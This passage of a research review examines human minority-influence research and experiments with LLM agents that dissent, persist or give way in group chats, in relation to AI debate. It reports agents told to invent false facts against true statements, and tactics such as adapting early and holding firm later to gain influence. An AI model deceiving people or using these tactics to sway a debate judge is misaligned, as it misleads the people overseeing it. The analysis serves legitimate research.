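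They later generalised this to how much thought the situation demands. If the topic hardly matters to people, they don't examine the message and tend to go along with the majority. If it matters a lot, they examine the message whoever sends it. A minority source makes much difference only between these extremes. Someone judging an AI debate has been asked to weigh arguments and may earn money for getting the answer right, so she is probably near the high end. On this account, she would examine a dissenter's arguments anyway, and dissent would add little.

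Careful thinking also doesn't have to end in agreement. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argued that minorities make people consider more possibilities, including some the minority never mentioned. In a 1983 experiment by Nemeth and Wachtler, groups looked for a simple figure hidden inside more complicated ones. Confederates pointed out one easy example and one difficult one. Participants copied these answers more when four confederates gave them than when two did. But those who heard the two-person minority found more correct examples of their own, even when the minority's difficult answer was wrong. Measuring only movement toward the dissenter's answer would miss this benefit.

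### The leniency contract

William Crano and his colleagues use what they call the leniency contract to explain why people who resist a minority on the disputed question might still give way on a related one. As Wood outlines it, when a dissenter belongs to our own group, we hear the argument out with an open mind and don't attack the person who makes it. In return, we don't expect to have to change our view on the issue itself. But because we haven't argued against it, the argument puts pressure on connected beliefs, and some of these shift.

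For example, a resident might urge her neighbours to close their street to cars. They listen politely because she is one of them, but they still oppose the closure. Her points about noise and accidents nevertheless make them a little more favourable to a lower speed limit.

The theory also offers a reason for delay. Once the related belief has changed, it no longer fits the old view on the main issue, and that view may shift over time to restore the fit. Crano and Chen tested this in 1998 with a follow-up session. People whose related attitudes had changed most right after a message from an in-group minority later changed on the main issue as well. This comes closer than most studies to what Moscovici predicted, because the delayed change appears in the people who should show it. But it is still a correlation within the experiment. Those who changed most at first may have found the arguments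 most convincing, and may have changed on the main issue later for that reason alone.

David and Turner also reported delayed change. In their 1996 experiments, minorities from the participants' own group had more influence on private answers given later than on public answers given immediately. Majorities from the same group had more influence on the immediate public answers, and participants rejected messages from outsiders throughout. Since the later answers were also the private ones, the comparison can't separate the effect of time from that of privacy. In a 1999 follow-up, a message from an extreme feminist minority had no immediate influence but did have a delayed one, mainly when the setting encouraged participants to see the feminists as part of their own group.

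All of this depends on group membership, which makes it hard to apply to AI. People may not give a chatbot the leniency they give a fellow student or neighbour, but they may not treat it as a rival group either. Butera and colleagues note that out-group minorities have sometimes produced at least as much conversion as in-group ones, so the in-group requirement is in dispute.

### Attitudes that survive a counter-argument

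Durability is another sign that people have really changed their minds. Robin Martin, Hewstone and other collaborators compared attitudes people formed after hearing from a minority with those formed after hearing from a majority. Butera and colleagues report that the attitudes formed after a minority's message were more resistant to a later opposing message, lasted longer and predicted behavior better. Martin and Hewstone expect these differences at moderate levels of involvement, where people give the minority's message more thought.

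In a debate, the opponent responds immediately. If a dissenter's opening makes people think harder, a rebuttal might have less effect than it would against the same opening from someone who spoke for the majority. This would be fine when the dissenter is right, but it would make the judge harder to correct when the dissenter is wrong, and a verdict taken before the rebuttal would not reveal that problem. However, the experiments used separate messages, so their results may not apply when a debater can answer the rebuttal.

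Persistent attitude change is also different from delayed change. If someone moves ten points on a scale today and is still eight points away from her old view next month, the change is persistent. It would be delayed if she moved two points today and was eight points away by next month.

### The sleeper effect

Persuasion researchers have a separate name for influence that grows with time, the sleeper effect. It dates from the Second World War, when Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film. The difference in opinion between those who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days.

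The usual explanation involves a discounting cue, which is information that gives people a reason to distrust a message. Suppose you read a good argument but aren't persuaded because you then learn that its author is unreliable. Weeks later you remember the argument but no longer connect it with the author, and your opinion shifts toward it. Hovland first thought that people forgot the source. When he found that they could still name it, he concluded that the link between source and message had weakened. In a later version, the message and the cue work like two opposing messages, and the cue's effect fades faster.

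A proper test needs a control group that receives no message. People who read the discounted argument must at first agree at least as much as this group does, and their agreement must then rise by more. If they start below the control group, the message initially put them off, and a later rise may just be recovery. In a relative sleeper effect, a trusted source loses influence while a distrusted one keeps what little it had, so the gap between them closes without anybody becoming more persuaded.

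Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called the sleeper effect "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate", except in two studies by Gruder and colleagues. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports. Among people who received a discounting cue, persuasion rose over time by an average of 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.15. A rise of 0.09 would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile.

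An effect this small is easy to miss. The average data set had 27 people in the discounting condition. Kumkale and Albarracín estimated a correlation of 0.42 between repeated measurements, which makes the standard error of the change roughly √(2 × (1 − 0.42) / 27) ≈ 0.21, more than twice the effect itself. A study would need around 1,100 people in that condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.09, so most of the older studies could not have settled the question.

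The average also mixes conditions that should produce the effect with conditions that shouldn't. The rise was larger when both the arguments and the cue had a strong initial impact, when people had more ability or motivation to think about the message, and when the cue came after the message. Initial impact also mattered in one of the Gruder experiments. A note declaring the message wrong completely cancelled the effect of an argument about a four-day working week, and agreement later rose by 0.44 standard deviations. The note only partly cancelled the initial effect of a second message, about a traffic rule, and agreement did not rise.

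In one experiment in the analysis, Moscovici and his colleagues (1981) attributed a message to either a rigid or a flexible minority. Agreement rose over time by 0.40 standard deviations after the rigid minority and fell by 0.23 after the flexible one. Rigid minorities usually have less direct influence at first, so this pattern suggests they might make up some of the loss later. But the intervals for both changes include zero, as does the interval for the difference between them (about −0.07 to 1.33). The experiment needs repeating with far more people before anyone relies on the result.

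The sleeper effect and conversion both involve delay, but for different reasons. In conversion theory, the source's persistence starts the thinking that later changes the person's mind. In the sleeper effect, the source only weakens the argument at first, and the argument's influence grows as people stop connecting the two. The sleeper effect also needs an argument worth remembering, which the confederates in the blue-slide experiment never gave. An experimenter could tell the two apart by keeping the arguments fixed and varying only how consistent the dissenter is. Conversion theory predicts a larger delayed change when the dissenter is consistent, while the sleeper effect gives no particular reason to expect one.

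In AI debate, telling a judge that an AI was assigned its answer gives her a reason to discount what it says. If she hears this only after a persuasive exchange, she may allow for it in her verdict but forget it later, so telling her beforehand is probably safer.

### How the four predictions stand

The most secure prediction is that steady dissenters have more influence than wavering ones. The blue-slide experiments produced the same result twice, and the 1994 review found a similar association across many kinds of task. It is less clear how much steadiness adds when a dissenter also gives good arguments, as a capable AI would.

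Contrary to what Moscovici expected, people resisted minorities on the disputed question about as much when they answered alone as when the source could see their answers. This evidence gives little reason to expect a private ballot for debate judges to reveal conversions that a public vote would hide, though such a ballot might be sensible on other grounds.

The evidence for larger changes on related questions is fairly good, at least when the dissenters belong to a group that people don't want to resemble. It is weaker when the dissenters are merely few in number, so the effect could easily fail to appear with an AI.

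The idea that a minority's influence grows after a delay has the least support. Several studies found that the influence lasts, and a few found that it increases, but the sleeper-effect analysis suggests that such increases are small on average and need special conditions. Follow-ups in AI persuasion studies could test this with much larger samples if they also measure people's views right after the conversation and include a control group that has no conversation.

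## One dissenting AI agent among three

In the experiments behind conversion theory, people faced disagreement from other people. Lee and Lee used language models instead, in group chats where each participant met three agents running on GPT-4o. They conclude that a single agent's steady dissent may have caused a delayed change resembling conversion. Their experiment helps compare the effect of one opponent with that of three, but it gives little support for either the delay or the conversion.

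### How the group chats worked

Each participant discussed one factual statement and one value statement, in random order. Half of the factual statements were true and half were false, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family". The value statements, such as that customers must always leave a tip at restaurants, had no right answer. Before the chat and after each of its four rounds, participants marked their opinion from −50 (strongly oppose) to +50 (strongly support) and their confidence from 0 to 100.

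Chance decided which of three conditions a participant joined:

- **Majority** (41 people): all three agents argued against the participant.
- **Minority** (43 people): one agent argued against her and the other two took her side.
- **Spreading dissent** (43 people): the chat began like the minority condition, but one of her allies joined the dissenter in the third round and the other in the fourth.

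The instructions assigned each agent a side. On factual questions, the agents had to argue from evidence, add new reasons and sometimes concede a small point. The dissenter was therefore more like Mugny's flexible minorities than like the confederates who said "green" 36 times.

An agent that opposed a true statement also had instructions to make up a plausible false fact. For instance, Cleopatra lived closer to the Moon landing than to the building of the Great Pyramid, but the agent was supposed to claim the reverse. So participants who started with the right answer heard invented evidence against it. Lee and Lee report how far people moved toward the agents, but not whether their answers became more accurate.

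### How far people moved

The agents had little effect on value questions. After four rounds, participants in the majority condition had moved an average of 5 points toward the agents, while those in the other two conditions had moved 2 points away from the dissenter. In each condition, about one in ten participants crossed from one side of the scale to the other.

Opinions on factual questions moved more. The table shows the average movement toward the opposing side, in points, and the share of people who crossed the midpoint at least once.

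| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Crossed sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 9.8 | 10.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 46.3% |
| Minority | 11.8 | 13.0 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 25.6% |
| Spreading dissent | 0.9 | −0.3 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 37.2% |

The shares in the last column correspond to 19, 11 and 16 people, including anyone who crossed over and then went back. The differences between the shares are not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

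People moved both toward and away from the agents, so the average shifts understate how much opinions changed. Regardless of direction, people finished an average of 39.5 points from their starting opinion in the majority condition, 28 in the minority condition and 24 in the spreading-dissent condition. The difference between the majority and minority conditions was reliable in the last two rounds. But some of the extra movement in the majority condition was away from the agents. The net shift there was 16.2 points toward them, which implies about (39.5 + 16.2) / 2 ≈ 28 points of movement toward the agents per person and 12 away. The same calculation for the minority condition gives 21 toward and 7 away. Three opposing agents seem to have changed people's opinions more than one did, without making people much more likely to move toward the agents.

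The spreading-dissent condition also shows how noisy these averages are. For the first two rounds it was identical to the minority condition, with one dissenter and two allies. Yet by the end of round two, people in the minority condition had moved 13 points toward the dissenter, while people in the spreading-dissent condition had not moved toward it at all. The agents' behavior can't explain this gap, which is several times larger than any gap between the majority and minority rows. Across both groups, the 86 people who had faced one dissenter for two rounds had moved about 6 points on average, compared with 10 for those who faced three opponents.

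The same problem affects the results on confidence. By the end, confidence in factual answers had risen by 28 points in the spreading-dissent condition and 14 in the minority condition, a reliable difference. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop paper on the same data, Lee and Lee (2026) suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. But most of the gap can't be the result of watching dissent spread, because it was already 10.6 points after round two, before any agent had changed sides, and it grew only to 13.8.

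The results on opinions fit their suggestion better. Between rounds two and four, people who watched the agents switch moved almost 9 points toward the dissenter's side, compared with less than 1 point in the minority condition. However, they had more room to move in that direction, and the difference between conditions in how opinions changed over time was not statistically reliable.

### Was the change delayed?

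Lee and Lee argue that the dissenter moved fewer people than the majority did but moved them more consistently. On factual questions, 32.6% of people in the minority condition (14 of 43) moved only toward the dissenter, while 24.4% of people in the majority condition (10 of 41) moved only toward the agents. The standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so the 8-point gap could easily be due to chance. The figure for spreading dissent was lower, at 18.6%.

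The timing of the shift is a bigger problem for their reading. In the minority condition, 11.8 of the final 13.7 points came in the first round. Each agent spoke once per round, so participants had not yet seen whether the dissenter would hold its position, and persistence could not have caused this early shift. The next three rounds, in which participants saw the dissenter stand firm and also heard more of its arguments, added about 2 points, compared with more than 6 in the majority condition. If anything, this is the opposite of what Moscovici predicted.

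These numbers are too noisy to rule out an effect of persistence. The difference between two conditions at any one measurement has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The lack of a reliable interaction between condition and time is therefore weak evidence that the time courses were the same. However, the averages show no sign of a delay, so they don't support a claim of delayed change.

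In the workshop paper, Lee and Lee describe the same results differently, writing that minority dissent "often delays updating rather than driving it". This would mean the dissenter was slowing a change that had some other cause, whereas in conversion the dissenter causes a change that appears late. The workshop paper also calls the change in the minority condition the smallest of the three, although the published figures show less movement in the spreading-dissent condition after every round.

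Each discussion lasted around 11 minutes and nobody measured opinions after the session, so even a clear rise in round four would only have shown that people took a few minutes to be persuaded.

### Was it conversion?

The experiment included neither of the usual tests for conversion. Participants gave all their opinions on the same sliders next to the chat, and nobody asked them about a related topic.

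Lee and Lee instead used a questionnaire that asked whether people had answered against their true belief because of social pressure (compliance) and whether their actual belief had changed (conversion). On factual questions, conversion ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 4.87 in the minority condition, 4.66 in the majority condition and 4.65 with spreading dissent, but these differences were not reliable. Compliance ratings were around 2.4 and did not differ reliably between conditions either.

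The conversion items probably did not measure changed beliefs. People gave ratings of about 4.5 on value questions, even though their opinions on those questions had hardly shifted in any consistent direction. They may have been reporting only that the discussion made them think. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also reported more conversion and more compliance, which suggests that the answers partly reflect a general willingness to admit being influenced by a machine.

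The experiment had no condition in which the dissenter wavered, so it can't test the best-supported prediction from the human research, that a steady dissenter has more influence than a wavering one. Some agents changed sides in the spreading-dissent condition, but these were the participant's allies, and the dissenter never moved.

The other missing comparison is a chat in which all three agents agree with the participant. Someone who starts at +45 can move 5 points in one direction and 95 in the other, so second thoughts alone would tend to move them toward the opposing side. Without this comparison, we don't know how much of the 13.7 points the dissenter caused.

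### Steady in its position or steady in opposing

Moscovici's dissenters kept the same position throughout, but the AI dissenter may not have. According to Lee and Lee, each agent had a fixed role, based on the participant's first answer, of supporting or opposing the participant's position. It is unclear whether the dissenter kept its original position when a participant changed sides.

Suppose a participant starts out believing that koalas are bears, and the dissenter persuades her that they are marsupials. If the agents' positions are fixed, the dissenter now agrees with her and the two agents that shared her original view disagree. If the dissenter must instead oppose whatever she currently thinks, it has to start arguing that koalas are bears. It would then be consistent in disagreeing with her but would contradict its own earlier arguments.

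In a 2025 draft of the paper, Lee and Lee described support and opposition as relative to the participant's current view in each round, which suggests that the agents switched sides when the participant did. The published paper suggests that each agent kept to one side. It says that the instructions stayed the same throughout in the majority and minority conditions, and its sample instruction tells the agent which side of the question to support. The sample conversations don't show which description is right, because no participant in them clearly changes sides.

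One person in the majority condition said that "All AIs aligned with what I already thought". This couldn't have happened if the three agents always opposed her current view. If their positions were fixed, she may have adopted their view and then found that they all agreed with her. Alternatively, the system may have misread her opening answer.

Fixed positions therefore seem more likely, but checking this would require the chat logs of the 11 people who crossed over in the minority condition. An agent that reversed itself whenever they agreed with it would have pushed them back toward their starting view, making dissent look weaker than it was. It would also have given them reason to stop listening to it.

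### What participants made of the dissenter

People rated the agents in the minority condition well above those in the majority condition. On factual questions, for example, average trust was 4.79 and 3.53, respectively. The minority score averages the ratings for the dissenter and for the two agents that took the participant's side, and the dissenter was rated slightly lower than those two, though the difference was not reliable. The scores are therefore not evidence that people trust a dissenter more than an agent that agrees with them, although Lee and Lee interpret them in their discussion as a preference for the minority agent.

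If the gap between the dissenter and the allies was as small as this suggests, the dissenter would still have scored higher than the agents in the majority condition. This is plausible because one objection from a group that mostly agrees with you is easier to take than three at once, and several people in the majority condition complained that the agents repeated themselves or seemed scripted.

In the workshop paper's analysis, some participants dismissed their allies as "yes-men" and thought the dissenter was more independent. People in the blue-slide experiment made a similar inference when they took steady resistance to the group as a sign of conviction. The inference was just as mistaken here, because all three agents used the same model and their instructions determined which one would disagree.

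Participants' comments suggest that content mattered more to them than persistence. They saw vague or repetitive disagreement as stubbornness. One person said "exact years and definitions" changed her mind. Another felt uneasy when the agent kept disagreeing, and checked the facts before changing position. The second comment is the best evidence for something like Moscovici's validation process, since the continued disagreement itself seems to have prompted the checking.

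A few comments can't show how common either reaction was, partly because people sometimes misjudge what persuaded them. Specific details are also a good sign only if they are true. An agent opposing a true statement could produce an exact year as easily as one opposing a false statement, because it was instructed to invent one.

### Groups of agents that agree

In the majority condition, participants heard three opposing arguments per round, while in the minority condition they heard one opposing argument and two supporting ones. Some of the majority's greater effect may therefore have come from the extra opposing arguments rather than from the number of agents who disagreed.

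In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had participants discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. They used the same arguments regardless of the number of agents. A single agent presented all of them, while agents in the larger groups took turns. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

When the agents disagreed with participants, people who talked to three agents moved 0.51 points toward the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who talked to one moved 0.16 points away from it. Dividing the same case among three speakers made it more persuasive, even though participants knew they were talking to AI agents. This supports the earlier worry that copies of an agent can add influence without adding evidence, but the result is not very robust because each group had only about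 30 people and the effect appeared on just one of the two topics.

Five agents did not do reliably better than one. Under social impact theory with an exponent of 0.5, they should have had about 29% more impact than three. Song and colleagues think that so much unanimous disagreement made people feel pushed and that some resisted. They did not test this explanation, but the back-and-forth movement in the majority condition of the GPT-4o experiment would fit it.

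When asked why they might have been influenced, people who faced three or five opposing agents reported more pressure to agree than those who faced one, but they did not report relying more on the agents' information. One participant compared the group to a high school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". The host, another AI that ran the discussion, also contributed to the pressure, since some participants said it had pointed out that all the other agents agreed. Only 6 of the 30 people in the five-agent group mentioned feeling any pressure when asked directly.

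If people treated agreement among AI agents as repetition, that was sensible, because several agents using the same model don't provide independent evidence. Worryingly, they still seem to have shifted their judgments. Asch's participants similarly gave answers they did not believe, and one dissenter was often enough to stop them.

### Freeing people from a majority

An AI dissenter can also weaken a majority's influence. In *Advocatus DiaBOTli*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Ballot ran an online experiment in which 94 participants faced a majority of confederates. A software agent either agreed with the confederates or dissented from them. Participants conformed less when the agent dissented, a medium-sized effect that did not depend on their attitudes toward AI or on whether the task was social or analytical. But the agent's dissent affected accuracy more on social tasks. Ballot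 therefore suggests that an AI's ability to break a majority's influence may be more general than its ability to exert influence of its own.

An AI dissenter can free people from the majority or persuade them of its own answer, and these effects are easy to confuse. Suppose the right answer is A and the majority says B. Without a dissenter, 30% of participants go along with B, but when an AI says C, only 12% do. If the other 18% now say A, the AI has freed them from the majority without persuading them of C, whereas if they say C, it has persuaded them. If the AI says A instead, the two effects can't be told apart, because people who trust their own eyes and people who follow the AI give the same answer. Asch's extreme dissenters, who were even more wrong than the majority, show that human dissenters can free people without persuading them. A similar test with an AI would be cheap to run.

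The GPT-4o experiment can't measure how much a dissenter relieves pressure from a majority, because in the minority condition two of the three agents agreed with the participant. When these two allies replaced two of her three opponents, her total movement on factual questions fell from 39 points to 28. The allies relieved the pressure, so the drop isn't evidence that the remaining opponent made her more independent.

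Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied real disagreement within a panel of AI models. Their 348 participants predicted things like whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, saw advice from one, three or five models, and then gave a final answer. The models were simple decision trees, each right on exactly 70% of cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. When the panel largely agreed, people relied on it too much. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused participants.

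It is reasonable to rely less on a divided panel. If three models make independent errors and each is right 70% of the time, a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time (0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³)). When they split two to one, the majority's answer is right only 70% of the time. The real difference in accuracy was probably smaller, since the models learned from the same data and would often make the same mistakes. The cases that divided them may also have been harder for people, which could explain some of the drop in reliance without any social pressure.

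This reasoning doesn't apply to a dissenter instructed to disagree, because it would object to a correct answer as readily as to a wrong one. Suppose a unanimous panel is right 93% of the time and someone adds an agent that always objects. If the objection makes a judge switch to the other answer in one case out of ten, regardless of who is right, she conforms less, but her accuracy falls to 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 7% ≈ 84%. The added dissenter would help her only if its arguments were much more convincing when the panel is wrong than when it is right.

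## AI agents that hold their wording and agents that change their minds

In Lee and Lee's group chats, the dissenter never changed its position, so their results couldn't show whether its firmness mattered. Two other experiments varied how firm an AI agent was, with seemingly opposite results. In one, agents that stuck to their own wording appeared to gain influence over a group's ideas. In the other, people changed their minds more when an AI agent beside them changed its own.

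### Forty rounds with one shape

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Lin Chen and colleagues had groups of 24 players, some of them people and the rest AI agents, describe a tangram, a figure made of seven flat pieces. One person might see a rabbit in it and another a few triangles on a square. In each of 40 rounds, every player got a new random partner. Both wrote one sentence about the figure, then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more money for closer matches. They knew that a partner could be an AI, but not how many AIs were playing.

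To compute the score, a language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two sentences with the same meaning score close to 1. The measure of group agreement is the average score over all pairs of players in the last round.

Agreement reached 0.695 in a group with only people. It was 8% higher with three agents, fell to 0.534 with eight, and rose to 0.725 with eighteen. But the group with three agents settled on descriptions like those people give, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with eighteen settled on "triangle" and "square". With eight agents, neither kind of description won. Eight agents made up a third of the group, more than the 25% at which confederates could replace an established name in the 2018 study by Centola and colleagues, but this group had no established description to replace.

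### Adoption, persistence and influence over ideas

Chen and colleagues measured two tendencies that pull against each other:

persistence = sim(my sentence now, my sentence last round)

adoption = sim(my sentence now, partner's sentence) − sim(my last sentence, partner's sentence)

Here "sim" is the similarity score. If a player's last sentence scored 0.40 against their partner's and their new one scores 0.55, their adoption is 0.15. As printed, the formula uses the partner's sentence from the current round, which the player hasn't seen when writing. This may be a notation error. If it isn't, adoption measures movement toward the group in general more than copying from one partner.

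Both people and agents adopted more in the first 20 rounds and persisted more in the last 20. Persistence rose by 0.143 for people and 0.059 for agents. People also adopted more than agents did in the early rounds. The agents therefore gave everyone else fairly stable behavior to adjust to, even when nobody had told them to.

To measure the agents' influence, the researchers took every word still in use in each of the last five rounds and counted who had used it in the three rounds beginning with its first appearance. Suppose 16 people used "rabbit" a total of eight times in those three rounds and eight agents used it twice. That is 0.5 uses per person and 0.25 per agent, so the word's score is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) ≈ 0.33. A score of 0 means only people used the word in those rounds, and 1 means only agents did. The agents' lexical influence is the average score of all surviving words, weighted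 by how common they were at the end. Conceptual influence is calculated the same way, but with clusters of similar descriptions in place of words.

The conceptual-to-lexical ratio is the agents' conceptual influence divided by their lexical influence. A ratio above 1 means the agents shaped the ideas more than the vocabulary. If everyone ends up writing "a rabbit with triangle ears", the agents may have supplied the word "triangle" while people supplied the idea of a rabbit, and in that case the ratio is below 1.

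### Telling the agents to hold or to copy

The researchers tested whether persistence matters by keeping the number of agents at eight and changing the agents' instructions. In one session, the agents had to keep their wording and sentence structure as stable as possible. In another, they had to reuse and imitate their partner's phrasing. A further session used a smaller, weaker model with no special instruction.

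| Eight agents among 24 players | Group agreement | Conceptual-to-lexical ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No special instruction | 0.534 | 0.599 |
| Told to keep their own wording | about 0.48 | 1.304 |
| Told to adopt their partner's wording | no reliable change | 0.342 |
| Weaker model, no special instruction | 0.725 | 0.462 |

Persistent agents lowered agreement by 9.6% and more than doubled the ratio. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that rigid agents fail to find common ground with people but dominate the group's ideas, while agents that copy keep the group together but lose influence over its ideas. They attribute the weaker model's lack of influence to its inability to keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, though a weaker model differs in other ways too.

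The people may have agreed with one another as much as before, even though average agreement in the group fell. Of the 276 possible pairs in a group of 24, 128 consist of one person and one of the eight agents. If only those pairs became less similar, by about 0.11, the average would fall by the observed 0.05.

The rise in the ratio is also hard to interpret, because the ratio goes up when the lexical score falls, even if the conceptual score stays the same. With a conceptual score of 0.36, for example, a drop in the lexical score from 0.60 to 0.28 raises the ratio from 0.6 to 1.3. Both scores also count the agents' own sentences, so eight agents that repeat a geometric description to the end will keep it among the surviving ideas even if no person takes it up. "Conceptual dominance" is therefore too strong a description of what the persistent agents achieved.

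A bigger weakness is that each row of the table comes from a single group. The 16 people in it influenced one another for 40 rounds, so they are closer to one observation than 16. Nemeth (1982), in *Estabilidad de la posición de una facción e influencia*, reports that people in minority-influence experiments repeatedly resembled members of their own group more than members of other groups. Conventions probably vary even more between groups, since a lucky early match can spread. With one group per condition, no significance test can separate the effect of the instructions from ordinary differences between groups.

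### Adapt early, hold firm later

Chen and colleagues conclude that, to have the most influence, an agent should adapt to people's language at first, to gain initial acceptance, and hold its position later. The most persistent and the most accommodating agents are less influential. This is plausible, and it suggests that a debater in AI debate could gain from appearing to listen in the opening rounds.

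But no agent in the experiment had instructions to do this. The conclusion comes from comparing agents that held their wording throughout with agents that copied throughout, and reasoning that something in between must work best. The agents without special instructions did move slightly from adopting to persisting, yet their ratio was less than half that of the persistent agents. If the ratio is the measure of influence, persisting throughout worked best, and early adaptation looks better only if agreement counts as well.

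A direct test would tell some agents to copy for 20 rounds and then hold their wording, and others to hold their wording for 20 rounds and then copy. Both would spend the same time on each behavior, so any difference would come from the order. The test would need many groups per condition.

Players' answers to the questionnaire after the game fit compliance better than conversion. The more agents a group had, the less people agreed with its final description, even when they had ended up using it. People were also less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it, by almost half a point on a five-point scale. This reluctance disappeared in the group with eighteen agents, but that group had only six people. Players also earned money for matching, so they had a reason to write "triangle" even if they still saw a rabbit.

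### An AI listener that gives way

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, studied an agent that changes its mind in front of a person. This agent listened alongside the person while a separate AI, which never changed its position, did the persuading.

The 480 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, had reported irregular or unbalanced eating. The persuader, running on GPT-4.1, spent five turns encouraging them to eat better. In three of the four conditions a second agent called Yuu listened too, and replied to the persuader before the participant did. Each condition had 120 people:

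- **No listener:** the participant talked to the persuader alone.
- **Persuaded after a chat:** Yuu and the participant first had a friendly five-turn conversation about another habit, such as cleaning. Yuu then doubted the persuader for two turns and came round in the third.
- **Unpersuaded after a chat:** the friendly conversation was the same, but Yuu kept raising doubts to the end.
- **Persuaded without a chat:** Yuu came round in the third turn, but had not talked with the participant beforehand.

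Before the conversation, participants rated from 1 to 5 how often they ate three meals a day or whether they considered nutritional balance. Afterwards, they rated how often they would like to eat three meals a day or whether they would like to consider nutritional balance. Most people want to eat better than they do, so the change in wording probably raised scores in every condition, but comparisons between conditions are still fair.

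Attitudes changed 0.625 points more when Yuu was persuaded after a chat than when it held out after one. They also changed 0.425 points more when Yuu was persuaded after a chat than when it was persuaded without one. Measured against having no listener at all, the results look different:

| Yuu's behavior | Attitude change compared with no listener | Reliable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuaded after a chat | +0.27 | No |
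| Persuaded without a chat | −0.16 | No |
| Unpersuaded after a chat | −0.36 | Yes |

The experiment's clearer result is that a listener who keeps doubting makes the persuader less effective. The experiment doesn't establish that adding a persuaded listener makes the persuader more effective. Participants also rated the persuader least persuasive when Yuu held out, but ratings in no condition differed reliably from those in the condition without a listener.

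The agent with the clearest effect was the one that never changed its position, which mostly resolves the apparent conflict with the research on steadiness. But that agent defended the participant's existing habits, so from her point of view it was an ally rather than a dissenter.

Yuu's arguments could explain much of this. When it held out, it supplied objections for five turns instead of two. In one sample conversation, it complained about the extra washing-up and the taste of frozen vegetables, and the participant took up the same complaints. When it gave way, it stopped objecting and offered encouraging remarks. Nemeth found something similar in 37 mock juries that began with four jurors on one side and two on the other. A lead of more than seven comments for one verdict predicted the result in all but one jury, regardless of how many people had made those comments. This is only a correlation,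 since jurors also speak up for verdicts they already favour, but it is a good reason to count Yuu's arguments before attributing the effect to its change of mind.

The timing is more suggestive, because participants' acceptance jumped between the second and third turns, just when Yuu gave way, with or without the earlier chat. It did not jump when Yuu held out. However, participants gave these ratings after the whole conversation, when they already knew how it had ended. They reread each of their messages and judged how far they had accepted the argument at the time. Their acceptance had also started lower than that of people with no listener, so part of the jump may have been recovery from Yuu's first two objections.

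### Losing an ally

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes a line-judging experiment with a human dissenter who changed sides. For six trials, the participant's partner gave correct answers while the majority gave wrong ones. With this support, 18 of 27 participants never yielded. When the partner then joined the majority, participants' errors rose abruptly to about the level of people who had faced a unanimous majority from the start. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room for an appointment with the dean.

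An ally who defects thus seems to do more damage than having no ally. Nemeth suggests that the defection lends credibility to the other side and makes the abandoned position look worse. She also describes how a majority first ridicules a persistent minority, but once one majority member changes sides, others tend to follow. The persuader in the eating experiment began in a similar minority position, outnumbered two to one by listeners with doubts. When Yuu gave way, the participant was outnumbered instead.

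Asch's comparison between deserting and leaving roughly matches the comparison between a persuaded listener and no listener. After a friendly chat, the difference was in the direction Asch would expect, but it was not reliable. The chat made a persuaded Yuu more influential, which makes sense if people care more about losing someone they have got to know. The experiment had no condition with an unpersuaded Yuu and no chat, so it can't show whether friendliness also makes a holdout more influential.

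Yuu's change of mind was also uninformative. Its hidden instructions switched in the third turn whatever the persuader had said, so it would have accepted bad advice at the same point.

### Bending without giving up the position

In *Negotiations, image of the other and the process of minority influence*, Mugny (1975) found that a flexible human minority can have more influence than a rigid one. Neither experiment reproduces this. The agents that copied their partners gave up their wording altogether, and Yuu gave up its position. An agent that kept its geometric idea but borrowed a partner's words, as in "the rabbit's ears are two triangles", would be closer to Mugny's flexible minority.

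A similar result from the blue-slide research complicates the case for patterned answers. Nemeth reports that confederates who matched their answers to the brightness of the slides had no more influence than those who always said "green-blue". So some of the advantage that the matching confederates had over those who always said "green" may have come from making a less extreme claim rather than from the pattern. The equivalent in a debate would be to defend a moderate version of an answer from the start, where the question allows one.

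Persuaders who concede their main point usually fail to persuade. In the persuasion experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders who abandoned their assigned position succeeded in only 5 of 29 trials where the other person disagreed with it. Some may have conceded because they were already failing. But in one of the experiments, 41% of the human concessions came in the persuader's first message, which suggests that some people never believed the position they had to argue.

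Changing position can also make users trust an AI less when they see no good reason for the change. Song et al. (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, built a chatbot that always opposed the user. When users changed their opinion during the discussion, it switched sides to keep opposing them, and they found it less trustworthy. Yuu's reversal, by contrast, followed three turns of argument, so participants could see it as a response to the persuader's arguments.

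### What people would say a week later

The description game can't show whether firm agents lead people toward the truth or away from it, which is what matters most in a debate, because nobody can be wrong about whether a tangram looks like a rabbit. The eating experiment can't show this either. Its advice is mostly sound, but it measured what people wanted to do and had no condition with bad advice.

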